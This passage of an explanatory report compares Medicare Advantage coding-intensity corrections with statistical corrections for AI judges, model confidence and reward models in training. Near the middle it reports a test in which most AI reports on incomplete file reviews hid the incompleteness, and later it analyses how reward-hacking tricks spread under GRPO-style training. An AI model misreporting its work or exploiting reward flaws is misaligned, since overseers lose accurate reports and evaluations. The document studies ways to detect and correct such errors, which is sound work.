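Dropping a diagnosis from the score amounts to a 100 percent cut on that diagnosis alone. Parties then earn nothing by inflating it, but they also earn nothing for reporting it when a person does have it.

MedPAC calculated each organisation's 2024 coding intensity under both the old model and V28. On average it was 8.8 percentage points lower under V28, and the reduction was usually larger for organisations that had coded more.

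| Coding intensity under the old model | Average change under V28 |
|---|---|
| More than 10% below traditional Medicare | +0.3 points |
| 0 to 10% below | −1.6 |
| 0 to 5% above | −7.9 |
| 5 to 10% above | −5.0 |
| 10 to 15% above | −5.5 |
| 15 to 20% above | −8.5 |
| 20 to 25% above | −11.5 |
| More than 25% above | −23.3 |

V28 achieves this without anyone estimating how much a particular insurer inflates. The main exception is the group that had coded 0 to 5 percent above traditional Medicare. A 7.9-point drop puts its average below traditional Medicare's, and the 5.9 percent cut then lowers it further.

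The cut matches inflation much less closely for individual organisations. Three of them had almost the same coding intensity under the old model, between 14.5 and 14.9 percent. Under V28, their coding intensities fell to 8.6, 0.5 and 11.8 percent. They had probably reached similar totals by adding different diagnoses, and V28 happened to remove more of what the second one reported.

### Excluding diagnoses by their source

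CMS can also refuse to count a diagnosis based on its source. In a health risk assessment, a patient answers health questions, often at a yearly wellness visit or a home visit arranged by the plan. MedPAC found that 5.7 million of the conditions identified this way in 2022, a third of the total, did not appear in any treatment record that year. Chart reviews were the only source for another 9.0 million conditions. Assessments and chart reviews together brought plans about $34 billion in 2023, or 8 percent of all MA payments, and accounted for about half of coding intensity.

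MedPAC argues that a condition should not raise the payment if nobody treats it all year. This rule removes inflation that audits miss. Mr. Smith's obesity diagnosis came from an old chart, so it would pass an audit, but under this rule it would not count unless a doctor also dealt with it during a visit. The rule is also easy to apply, because CMS only has to look for a matching record. A plan can satisfy it by arranging a visit at which a doctor notes the condition, though that costs more than searching old charts.

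In 2016 MedPAC recommended excluding diagnoses found only in health assessments and using two years of records so that traditional Medicare would miss fewer chronic illnesses. CMS would then cut scores by the remaining difference in coding. MedPAC now says that excluding chart reviews would fit the same approach. The final cut would have less inflation to offset, so it would take less from insurers that never relied on health assessments or chart reviews.

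CMS has adopted a small part of this for 2027 by excluding chart reviews that plans cannot link to a visit. In its January 2026 proposal, CMS argued that a chart review should never be the only record of a service and that some insurers might be filing reviews instead of visit records, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Proposes CY 2027 Growth Rate and Changes to Risk Adjustment* (2026).

The final version makes an exception for people who switch from one MA insurer to another, because payments depend on the previous year's diagnoses and the new insurer did not handle those visits. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) estimates that the exclusion will lower payments by 1.53 percent, compared with 1.78 percent without the exception. Health assessments and linked chart reviews will still count. CMS expects the underlying coding trend to raise scores by 2.5 percent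 in 2027, which is more than the estimated reduction from the exclusion.

Payment rules often become milder between proposal and adoption. Patil and Schmidt of Georgetown University note that CMS proposed introducing V28 all at once in 2024, then phased it in after insurers objected.

### Will insurers adapt?

MedPAC's figures for V28 provide little evidence of how insurers will respond to it, because the 2024 scores rest on diagnoses from 2023, when CMS was still paying entirely under the old model. *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, by Correa and Patil, cites as evidence of a response the training, coding manuals and AI tools that companies now sell for V28. This shows demand for new ways to raise scores, but not yet how well they work.

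Between 2014 and 2016, CMS phased in an earlier revision of its model that dropped some over-reported diagnoses. MedPAC estimates that this lowered coding intensity by about 2.5 percentage points, but it also found that coding grew faster during the change, and by 2023 coding intensity had reached 17 percent. Plans had shifted to diagnoses that still raised their payments. If they do so again, CMS will have to keep revising its list, and each revision will remove some information about who is really ill.

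### Paying less for a diagnosis

CMS could instead keep an easily inflated diagnosis in the model and lower its price. Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Feature Selection*, study when that works better than dropping it. In their model an insurer pays to add diagnoses, and each additional one costs more than the last. It therefore adds diagnoses in proportion to the price it receives for them, and the government pays that price for each one:

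payment for inflation = k × price²

Here k measures how easy the diagnosis is to inflate. Halving the price cuts the payment for inflation to a quarter and still leaves some extra payment for people who have the illness. Kaur and colleagues conclude that ease of inflation alone is a poor reason to drop a diagnosis. Dropping it makes more sense if it predicts little about costs, or if it usually occurs with a harder-to-inflate diagnosis that can replace it.

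They tested this on simulated records for 5,000 people, based on a national survey in which people reported their own illnesses. They took V28's prices as the true costs and added diagnoses to imitate the coding patterns that researchers have found in MA. Their method chose which conditions to keep and lowered the prices of those it kept. When it kept 25 of the 30 conditions in the data, its average squared error was about 40 percent lower than that of a model that kept all 30 and only lowered prices. It also did better than dropping the ten diagnosis groups that contribute most to coding intensity. Six of those groups occurred in the data, and the 25-condition model kept them all.

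The result comes from a simulation that assumes the government knows how easily insurers can inflate each diagnosis. Kaur and colleagues also examine what happens when the government doesn't know this. If CMS knew exactly how much insurers would inflate, it could use uniform deflation, keeping accurate prices and subtracting that amount from every score, and no other method would do better. Suppose instead that the accurate price of a diagnosis is 1 and that k could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5.

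| Correction | Worst-case squared error |
|---|---|
| Keep the price at 1 and subtract 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Halve the price and subtract nothing | 0.64 |
| Halve the price and subtract 0.375 | 0.31 |

The paper gives the first two results, and the third follows from its formula. A fixed deduction works poorly here because inflation could be a full point higher or lower than expected. Lowering the price narrows that range, so a deduction then works much better. The same calculation applies if k varies between insurers instead of being unknown, which is closer to the situation in MA.

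### Correcting only the outliers

The Affordable Care Act (ACA) of 2010 created a separate risk adjustment system for Americans who buy their own insurance or get it through a small employer. Insurers with healthier members pay into it, and those with sicker members in the same state receive the money. CMS audits these insurers too, but corrects the scores of only those whose errors are unusual.

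Auditors check a sample of each insurer's members and calculate a failure rate, the share of reported conditions that medical records do not support. Some conditions are harder to confirm than others. In CMS's *2024 Benefit Year HHS-RADV Results*, records supported 87 percent of heart failure diagnoses but only 46 percent of those in a category that includes colorectal and kidney cancers. CMS therefore sorts conditions into groups with low, medium and high failure rates and compares insurers within each group.

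An insurer counts as an outlier if its failure rate in any group differs significantly from the national average. Milliman's *A breakdown of ACA risk adjustment validation* (2019) describes the test then in use as a 95 percent confidence interval. CMS does not adjust scores for insurers inside the interval. It adjusts an outlier's scores across all its members, the kind of extrapolation that MA insurers have fought in court. These audits are much faster than those in MA. CMS's *2023 Benefit Year HHS Risk Adjustment Data Validation (HHS-RADV) Results* (2025) scheduled the resulting payment changes for July 2025, 19 months after 2023 ended.

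The original rule had a sharp threshold, which Wakely's *HHS RADV Final Rule* (2020) calls a "payment cliff". Suppose the average failure rate is 10 percent, the interval ends at 15 percent, and CMS moves outliers back to the average. An insurer with a failure rate of 14.9 percent loses nothing, while one at 15.1 percent loses 5.1 percent of its payment for those conditions. A rule in December 2020 replaced this jump with a sliding scale, so the adjustment starts small and grows as the failure rate moves further from the average.

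The sliding scale makes the penalty gradual, but an insurer well inside the interval can still report a few more false diagnoses without a penalty. If all insurers did so, the national average would rise and the interval would move up with it, so CMS would correct nobody.

A uniform cut removes average inflation but leaves the differences between insurers in place. An outlier rule removes only large deviations from the average. The outlier rule suits the ACA system, where insurers pay each other, because the transfers between them hardly change if they all inflate equally. In MA the government pays, so average inflation costs it money. CMS could combine the two methods there, using a uniform cut for the average and an outlier rule for the insurers furthest above it.

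### Estimating who inflates from the data

Matched cuts and targeted audits both depend on knowing which insurers inflate most, and the highest reported scores can point to the wrong ones. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, give an example with two insurers. Each gains by reporting a diagnosis for more of its members, but faces a cost that grows with the square of the exaggeration. A number λ represents how strongly this cost deters it. The insurer gains most when:

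reported rate = true rate + 1 / (2λ)

At the first insurer, 5 percent of members have the illness and λ is 10, so it reports 10 percent. At the second, 12 percent have it and λ is 30, so it reports about 13.7 percent. The second insurer reports more illness but exaggerates by only about 1.7 points, compared with 5 for the first.

Chang and colleagues prove that nobody can calculate λ from the reports alone, because the true rate is unknown. But the data can be used to rank insurers by how much they inflate if insurers face the same rewards and costs, the data include every relevant difference between their members, and similar people enrol with each insurer. Their method trains a model to predict what each insurer would have reported for another insurer's members. The insurer that would have reported more illness for the same people ranks as the heavier inflator.

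The researchers used artificial data on 20 insurers to test how quickly different rankings would lead auditors to the five worst. When insurers' members differed greatly in health, seven audits chosen by the best causal method found 86 percent of the five worst on average, compared with 52 percent for a method that looks for unusual records. In the most extreme version of the test, choosing the insurers with the highest reported rates was worse than choosing at random. When members were alike, the unusual-records method did slightly better than the causal one.

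The test on real data was much weaker. The researchers had no access to private insurers' claims, so they ranked states by how often doctors in traditional Medicare diagnosed uncomplicated diabetes, using records for 37,893 people. States that ranked higher tended to have more for-profit providers, but the strongest correlation was only 0.29. The researchers compared the ranking with 104 statistics, so about five should look significant by chance.

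A ranking also can't distinguish an insurer that invents illnesses from one that treats or prevents them better. Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, do this by looking at what happens to patients afterwards. A serious illness raises a person's risk of dying, but a false diagnosis does not. Suppose that in traditional Medicare, a condition raises the risk of death within the year by 20 percentage points. If members whom an insurer reports as having it face a risk only 15 points higher than similar members without it, the estimated share of false diagnoses is:

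(20 − 15) / 20 = 25 percent

Zapzalka and colleagues applied a fuller version of this calculation to people who moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan. Their earlier diagnoses came from traditional Medicare, so the new insurer could not have inflated the information used to find similar people. As a check, the researchers included two conditions that did not affect payment, and estimated rates of false reporting close to zero for both. The rates were clearly above zero for two conditions that raised payment, including malnutrition, which V28 later dropped. When the researchers examined one condition that raised payment separately at five insurers, only two insurers had rates significantly above zero.

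These results are more convincing because the method passed a test it could have failed. But it works only for conditions that strongly affect survival, and the researchers excluded those that raised the risk of death by less than 10 points. It also assumes that an illness is equally dangerous in both programmes. If an insurer finds mild but real cases that traditional Medicare would have missed, a smaller share of its members with the diagnosis will die, and the method will count some true diagnoses as false. Better treatment would have the same effect.

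Such mistakes do less harm if CMS uses the estimates to choose whom to audit. A wrongly suspected insurer would have to produce records but would keep the payment for every diagnosis its records supported, whereas a matched cut would take that money without anyone checking them. Chang and colleagues suggest first running their method alongside existing audits without acting on its results, which would show whether the insurers it ranks highest are the ones whose records fail the audits.

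## How are averages from AI judges and AI self-reports corrected?

In Medicare, the across-the-board cut and the audits are separate policies, but statisticians who study AI judges combine the two approaches. People check a small sample of the answers a judge has graded, then use the grading errors they find to correct the judge's average over all the answers it graded. Medicare's disputed audits also extrapolate from a sample, but they change a payment instead of an estimate. The correction doesn't change individual grades, so a wrong answer that the judge passed and nobody checked keeps its pass.

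### The judge's two error rates

Suppose that a judge marks every answer right or wrong. Its true-positive rate, q1, is the share of right answers that it passes. Its true-negative rate, q0, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a system gets a share θ of its answers right, the judge passes θq1 because they are right and it recognises them, and (1 − θ)(1 − q0) because they are wrong and it fails to catch them. In total it passes:

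p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

An overseer who knows both rates can solve this for the true accuracy:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this inverse formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

The judge inflates a system's score when the wrong answers it passes outnumber the right answers it fails. This happens whenever the system's true accuracy, θ, is below (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1). For example, a judge that passes 30 percent of wrong answers and fails 10 percent of right ones inflates the score of any system whose true accuracy is below 75 percent.

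Some AI judges are very lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most judges accepted over 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96 and 25 percent would inflate the score of any system that is right less than 95 percent of the time.

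Such a judge also understates the differences between systems. People checked the feedback from six of the models and found that 86.5 percent of it was valid for the worst model and 95.4 percent for the best. The judge would report 93.2 and 95.0 percent, shrinking the gap from about 9 points to less than 2.

The denominator of the inverse formula, q0 + q1 − 1, measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes both equally often. Here it is 0.21, so any error in the reported pass rate becomes almost five times as large in the corrected figure.

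### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't require separate estimates of the two rates. People give gold labels to a random sample of answers, and the overseer subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its average on everything:

corrected average = judge's average on all answers − (judge's average on the sample − gold average on the sample)

Suppose an AI judge passes 69 percent of 10,000 answers. In a sample of 200 of them, the judge passes 138, but people pass only 120. The judge's pass rate in the sample is therefore 9 points too high, and subtracting this from 69 percent gives a corrected rate of 60 percent. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference (PPI) gives the judge's scores less weight when they track the human labels poorly. At a weight of zero, the estimate uses only the human labels.

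Lee and colleagues show that PPI can go wrong if the system's accuracy changes after the audit. When a system is right 60 percent of the time, a judge with q1 = 0.95 and q0 = 0.7 marks 69 percent of its answers as right, which is 9 points too high. If the next batch of questions is harder and the system gets only 40 percent right, the judge marks 56 percent as right, which is 16 points too high. Subtracting the 9 points found in the audit leaves 47 percent. The inverse formula still gives the correct answer, (0.56 − 0.3) / 0.65 = 40 percent, as long as the judge's two rates have not changed.

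### Two systems, one correction

The judge's error rates can differ between systems, for example because it favours one system's style. Suppose that systems S and L are each right 60 percent of the time. The judge passes 95 percent of right answers from both, but it rejects 90 percent of wrong answers from S and only 70 percent from L.

| | System S | System L | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% | 0 |
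| Judge's report | 61% | 69% | 8 points |
| Inverse formula, shared q0 of 0.8 | 54.7% | 65.3% | 10.7 points |
| PPI, shared subtraction of 5 points | 56% | 64% | 8 points |
| Either method, separate audits | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Both shared corrections work like uniform deflation. They bring the average of the two systems to 60 percent, but they lower S's score for leniency that only L received. The shared inverse formula also widens the false gap in the raw scores from 8 points to about 10.7, because it divides the gap by 0.75.

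James Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) tested corrections on real answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to questions from a standard benchmark. On biology questions, one judge's value of q0 + q1 − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. A shared correction ranked the better model lower, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. The judges treated the two models more evenly on mathematics questions, and the corrections worked better there.

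Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, found similar differences when judges predicted which of two answers a person had preferred. When people preferred another model's answer to one from Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o-mini agreed 74 percent of the time if the other model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 44 percent if it was Qwen3-235B. Each percentage is based on about 25 cases, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

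A shared correction can work if a judge's error rates are the same for every system. Jain and colleagues assumed this and estimated each judge's rates from people's labels on five systems. Their corrected scores were off by at most 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule, which rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 judges did. But an overseer can't tell whether the assumption holds without labelling some answers from each system, which reduces the amount of labelling saved.

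A judge's scores may need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulates a judge that favours long text and uses it to test a feature that makes an AI coach's feedback plainer and shorter. The judge's agreement with people is 0.83 by a standard measure, which most researchers would find reassuring. The feature's true effect is an improvement of 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge's scores show a drop of 0.08 points. With 15 gold labels for each version, prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the improvement at 1.43 points.

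For ratings on a scale, Arawjo found that uncorrected judges produced the most false discoveries when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when a judge has little random error.

An overseer who knows that the judge favours length could instead subtract points for length. But if longer answers are in fact better, this removes deserved points too. In simulations, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that such corrections began to do harm once the correlation between the penalised feature and true quality passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. The threshold was higher when the judge was more biased.

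### How many labels are enough?

The table shows roughly how many gold labels an overseer needs to estimate a system's accuracy to within 5 points with 95 percent confidence. It assumes the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers. The last row uses the lenient judge of Python feedback and a system that is right 86.5 percent of the time.

| Case | Gold labels alone | Inverse formula | PPI | Tuned PPI |
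|---|---|---|---|---|
| System S (q1 = 0.95, q0 = 0.9) | 370 | 140 | 110 | 100 |
| System L (q1 = 0.95, q0 = 0.7) | 370 | 410 | 220 | 190 |
| Python feedback (q1 = 0.96, q0 = 0.25) | 180 | 2,000 | 200 | 165 |

For system S, the judge saves almost three-quarters of the labelling. For system L, an overseer who uses the inverse formula needs more labels than one who ignores the judge. For the Python feedback, even tuned PPI saves only 15 labels. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than the inverse formula unless the judge is perfect. The inverse formula has the advantage of staying unbiased when accuracy changes.

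Lee and colleagues worked out when the inverse formula beats using the same labels to measure accuracy directly. Under their condition, a judge that recognises right and wrong answers equally well must be correct more than 85 percent of the time. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On an easier benchmark, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it.

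Chen and colleagues' test also used Chatbot Arena votes, with 41 to 49 gold labels for each pair of models. The 90 percent confidence intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI and 76 to 96 points wide with the inverse formula. By the usual formula, the gold labels alone would give intervals of about 23 to 26 points, so these judges seem to have saved no labelling.

Arawjo gives a formula for judging in advance whether a judge is worth using. Let m be the number of gold labels, N the total number of answers, and ρ the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. With tuned PPI, the labels are worth as much as this many labels without a judge:

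m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

If 50 of 1,000 answers are labelled and ρ² is 0.4, the corrected average is as precise as one from 81 labels alone. If ρ² is 0.8, it is as precise as one from 208. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each system and sets 15 as the minimum. He also advises against using a judge if ρ² is below 0.2, because small samples can eliminate the gain that the formula predicts. The labelled answers must be different from those used to write the judge's instructions, or the audit will underestimate the judge's errors.

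A few gold labels can still be useful when combined with AI judgments. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated how many of a shopping site's top four search results were relevant. With 30 gold labels alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding judgments from Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model, cut it to 3.50, about what 48 labels alone would have achieved. Using 3,000 judgments worked nearly as well as using 60,000.

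Divekar then used PPI with 100 gold labels, which experts produced in two hours, to rank three versions of a live search system. A later trial with customers confirmed the ranking. The judge's uncorrected scores had not distinguished the versions.

### The right order on the wrong scale

The correlation in Arawjo's formula is often low on open-ended work. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge set-ups with workers who rated AI-written work from their own occupations. The judges included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The workers found 61.1 percent of the responses acceptable without edits, while the judges' figures for the same responses ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 percent.

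On a nine-point scale, 29 of the 33 AI judges were too harsh, giving lower average scores than the workers did. Claude Opus 4.7 was the harshest, averaging 3.2 points below the workers. An overseer who assumed that AI judges inflate scores, and so cut them all, would have moved most of these averages further from the workers'.

All 33 judges ordered pairs of responses better than chance. The best agreed with workers on about 66 percent of pairs, compared with 64 percent for a simple statistical model that used only the words in the response. Judges that ordered responses equally well could still give very different scores. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 and one fine-tuned judge had almost the same accuracy, but their average scores differed by 4.4 points.

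A judge like this can help someone choose the best of several drafts, but not estimate how many are good enough to use. Choosing the judge that ordered pairs best led to an average error of 10.5 points in the estimated share of acceptable work on other tasks, compared with 5.8 points when choosing the judge that estimated this share most accurately.

Recalibrating the scores against workers' ratings removed nearly all the error in the mean. But the share of responses with recalibrated scores above the acceptance mark was still wrong by about 11 percentage points for a typical judge, because the recalibrated scores were bunched too closely around the average and too few reached the mark. When Lyu and Thompson calibrated the probability of acceptance instead, almost none of this error remained. But a constant estimated from the labels did about as well, so the judge's scores had added nothing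 to the estimate of the average.

PPI gained very little here either. The best judge's ρ² was 0.085, so by Arawjo's formula, 50 human labels among 1,000 responses are worth about 54 labels without PPI. Each response had only one worker's rating, so some of the disagreement between the judge and the workers may come from the workers.

Recalibration also does little to improve how judges rank responses. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), rank agreement between judges and people rose from 0.67 to 0.69 on one task after recalibration and fell from 0.49 to 0.46 on another.

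### Choosing which answers to audit

PPI is reliable even when the judge is poor, because auditors choose the labelled cases at random. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this with a related method at audit rates of 5, 10 and 15 percent. The researchers biased the judges, made them share the same errors, and had them all fail together on about 8 percent of cases. The estimates remained valid each time, and worse judges only increased the number of labels the method needed.

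But a purely random sample may contain too few of the errors that matter. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a small language model to label 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not, to measure the pay premium for remote jobs. About 95 percent of the jobs it labelled remote were remote, so checking those labels alone would have found few errors.

The errors were among the jobs the model had not labelled as remote. It missed 55 percent of the jobs that employers had marked as remote, and the missed jobs paid about 8 percent more than comparable ones it caught. Better-paid jobs tend to have longer advertisements, which may mention remote work only once, near the end. The missed jobs lowered the estimated pay gap from about 15 percent to 9 percent.

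A random sample of 250 advertisements would contain only about 18 of these misses, spread over the ten groups of jobs that Farahat compared. The sample would be unbiased, but with fewer than two misses per group on average, the correction would be very imprecise. Labelling more advertisements with the model wouldn't help, because the precision depends on the audit.

Farahat's solution is to sample at random within each group, from both the jobs labelled remote and the rest. After a small first round, auditors read more cases where the errors seem to be, and weight each case according to how likely they were to pick it. They do not see the salary, since it might influence them. Auditors checking an AI judge would likewise not see the judge's verdict or the name of the system that wrote the answer.

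Suppose that a judge grades 10,000 answers and passes 300 wrong ones, all of them among the 1,000 longest. A random audit of 200 answers would find about six, and its estimate of the total would have a standard error of about 120. If the auditors instead read 100 of the longest answers and 100 of the others, they would find about 30 wrong passes among the long answers and none among the rest. Weighting each group by its size gives:

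1,000 × 0.30 + 9,000 × 0 = 300

The standard error falls to about 46, but this is optimistic because it assumes there are no wrong passes among the shorter answers. Finding none in 100 is still compatible with a rate of up to about 3 percent, which would mean 270 more wrong passes among the other 9,000. The auditors would have to read more of the shorter answers to rule this out.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a correction that allows the judge's error rates to differ between groups of answers. For some subjects, though, people may need to do the grading. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) says that expert ratings remain the standard for assessing safety and mental health, and that AI ratings can substitute for expert ones only where the question is well defined and mistakes do little harm.

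### Rescaling a model's stated confidence

A model's stated confidence in its answers can also be too high. A common correction is temperature scaling, which turns each confidence c into log-odds, divides them by the same number T, and turns the result back into a confidence c′:

log(c′ / (1 − c′)) = log(c / (1 − c)) / T

If T is above 1, every confidence moves towards 50 percent. An overseer can choose T so that the average confidence on a set of labelled questions matches the share the model got right. The answers stay in the same order of confidence, because a higher stated confidence always gives a higher corrected one.

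The correction can still be wrong for particular kinds of question. Suppose a model states 90 percent confidence on 100 arithmetic questions and 100 legal ones. It gets 90 percent of the arithmetic questions right but only 60 percent of the legal ones, for an average of 75 percent. Setting T to 2 lowers its confidence on every question from 90 to 75 percent. That matches its average accuracy but is 15 points too low for arithmetic and 15 points too high for law.

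A user who checks every answer with a confidence below 80 percent would check none of the 200 answers before the correction and all of them after it. Scaling each subject separately would leave the arithmetic confidences unchanged and use a T of about 5.4 for the legal answers, so the user would check only those. But the overseer needs gold labels for both subjects and has to know that they need separate treatment.

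Models also need different values of T. The OpenAI model that was about 98 percent confident and right 82 percent of the time needs a T of about 2.6. Applying that T to a well-calibrated model would lower its 90 percent confidence to 70 percent.

Temperature scaling also can't move a confidence from above 50 percent to below it. It therefore couldn't have corrected ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts in geometric analysis, which were all at least 50 percent when the true rate was about 10 percent. Subtracting about 2.75 from the log-odds of every forecast brings the average close to the true rate, turning 55 percent into 7 percent and 85 percent into 27 percent. These corrected forecasts are closer to the model's success rates in those ranges than the results of multiplying every probability by 0.167, but they are based on the same small set of conjectures.

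The judge formulas also apply to a model's claims about finished work, since the model is in effect judging itself. In the file-review test by Smyth and colleagues, 80.4 percent of the reports on incomplete reviews did not disclose that the work was incomplete. If every complete review were reported as complete, q1 would be 1 and q0 would be 0.196. Based on the reports, 87 percent of reviews would then appear complete, when only 32 percent were.

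With those two rates, the inverse formula recovers the 32 percent. But the models differed widely, and the worst reported only 4 percent of its incomplete reviews as incomplete. For that model, q0 + q1 − 1 is 0.04, so a one-point error in the share of reviews reported as complete becomes a 25-point error in the corrected figure. The overseer would do better to ignore that model's reports and count completed reviews from the logs.

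## Does deflating a reward change what a model learns?

When an AI judge's grades are too high, an overseer can correct their average without changing any individual grade. But training depends on the individual grades, which determine which answers become more likely. Uniform deflation lowers them all together, and most training methods respond only to the differences between them, so a model often still gets the full benefit of an inflated grade. By contrast, an insurer under Medicare's 5.9 percent cut keeps 94 cents of each dollar it gains by inflating its scores.

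### What a cut does to the end point of training

In its usual notation, the formula for the ideal end point of training is:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r/β)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x before training, π(y|x) is its probability afterwards, r is its score, and β is again the strength of the penalty for straying. If an overseer subtracts a constant c from every score, the last factor becomes:

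exp((r − c)/β) = exp(r/β) × exp(−c/β)

The term exp(−c/β) is the same for every answer, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Training therefore produces the same probabilities as it would if nothing had been subtracted. This holds even if the overseer subtracts a different constant for each prompt.

A percentage cut of δ has a small effect:

exp((1 − δ)r/β) = exp(r / [β/(1 − δ)])

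Cutting every score by a fraction δ has the same effect as leaving the scores alone and raising β to β/(1 − δ). A 5.9 percent cut is equivalent to raising β by about 6 percent. When β is 0.5, an answer overrated by 0.35 points is 2.01 times as likely as an equally good, correctly scored one before the cut and 1.93 times as likely after it. Reducing that ratio to 1.1 would take an 86 percent cut, which would also leave an answer that really was 0.35 points better only 1.1 times as likely.

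Developers can also use a reward model without any training by generating n answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n. Neither kind of cut affects this choice, because the same answer still scores highest.

### Four answers to one prompt

Many developers train models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group:

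advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting a constant from every score lowers the group average by the same amount, so the advantages stay the same. Cutting every score by the same percentage also leaves them unchanged, because it shrinks each score's distance from the average and the standard deviation that distance is divided by in the same proportion. In standard GRPO, the penalty for straying from the reference model is a separate term, so the cut doesn't raise the penalty's effective weight, β, either.

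Suppose four answers score 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, but the last one should have scored only 0.5. The table shows their advantages under GRPO and under RLOO, which subtracts the average of the other scores from each score but does not divide by the spread.

| Scores used | GRPO, first three | GRPO, last | RLOO, first three | RLOO, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.13 | +0.40 |
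| All reduced by 0.1 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.13 | +0.40 |
| All cut by 10% | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.12 | +0.36 |
| Last corrected to 0.5 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.03 | −0.10 |

Neither uniform correction stops training from favouring the worst answer, but correcting only the last score reverses the sign of every advantage. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that another variant, Dr. GRPO, gives the same advantages as RLOO apart from a constant factor. A percentage cut therefore weakens Dr. GRPO's updates in the same way as RLOO's.

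Dividing by the spread also makes GRPO magnify tiny errors. If the first three answers score 0.60 and the last 0.61, the advantages are again −0.58 and +1.73. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that the division does harm when scores are noisy and close together, and that removing it improved the quality and variety of the trained model's answers when the scores came from a reward model.

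When the scorer wrongly passes an answer to a hard prompt, GRPO reinforces that answer especially strongly. Suppose all 20 answers to a prompt are wrong and the scorer passes one by accident. That answer's advantage is 4.4, whereas each passing answer would have an advantage of 1 if half the group had passed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the general result that GRPO gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest prompts.

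For the same reason, reducing the weight of one part of a reward may have no effect. Developers sometimes add a small bonus to the main reward, such as one for predictions that an agent makes as it works. If every attempt in a group fails, they all get the same main reward and differ only in the bonus. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that GRPO's division then cancels the weight on the bonus, so a weight of 0.01 has almost the same effect as a weight of 1.

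### When a uniform cut does matter

A cut can change training if the developer compares scores with a fixed pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 0.55 and answers earn a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. All four answers in the example pass, so they earn equal rewards and the model learns nothing from the group. After a 10 percent cut, the three accurately scored answers fall to 0.54 and fail. The inflated one falls to 0.90 and still passes, so training reinforces only that answer.

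The same thing happens when developers fine-tune the model on answers selected by score. With a fixed threshold of 0.55, the cut in scores would leave only the inflated answer in the training data. If the developer kept the top quarter instead, the cut would make no difference because it doesn't change the order of the answers.

Training without a baseline is a partial exception. It weights each answer's push by the raw score instead of by how far the score is from an average. All four scores are positive, so one update would make all four answers more likely. Subtracting 0.7 from every score would turn the first three pushes negative. Over many samples, though, subtracting a constant does not change the average direction of training, a result that *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) also relies on. The subtraction changes how noisy the individual updates are, while a percentage cut makes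 them smaller.

### Inflation that grows during training

An overseer usually estimates inflation from answers that the model gives before training. Suppose that 1 percent of those answers use a trick that the reward model overrates by 2 points, and that they are otherwise as good as the rest. Average inflation is then 0.02. With β at 0.5, training makes the trick about 55 times as likely relative to other answers, so its share rises to 36 percent and average inflation rises to 0.71. With β at 0.25, its share rises to 97 percent. Subtracting the original 0.02 would barely correct the final scores, and it would not have changed the training.

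In reward over-optimisation, true quality at first rises with the scores, then levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and measured true quality with the gold model.

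They described how far a model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gain in true quality followed two curves:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

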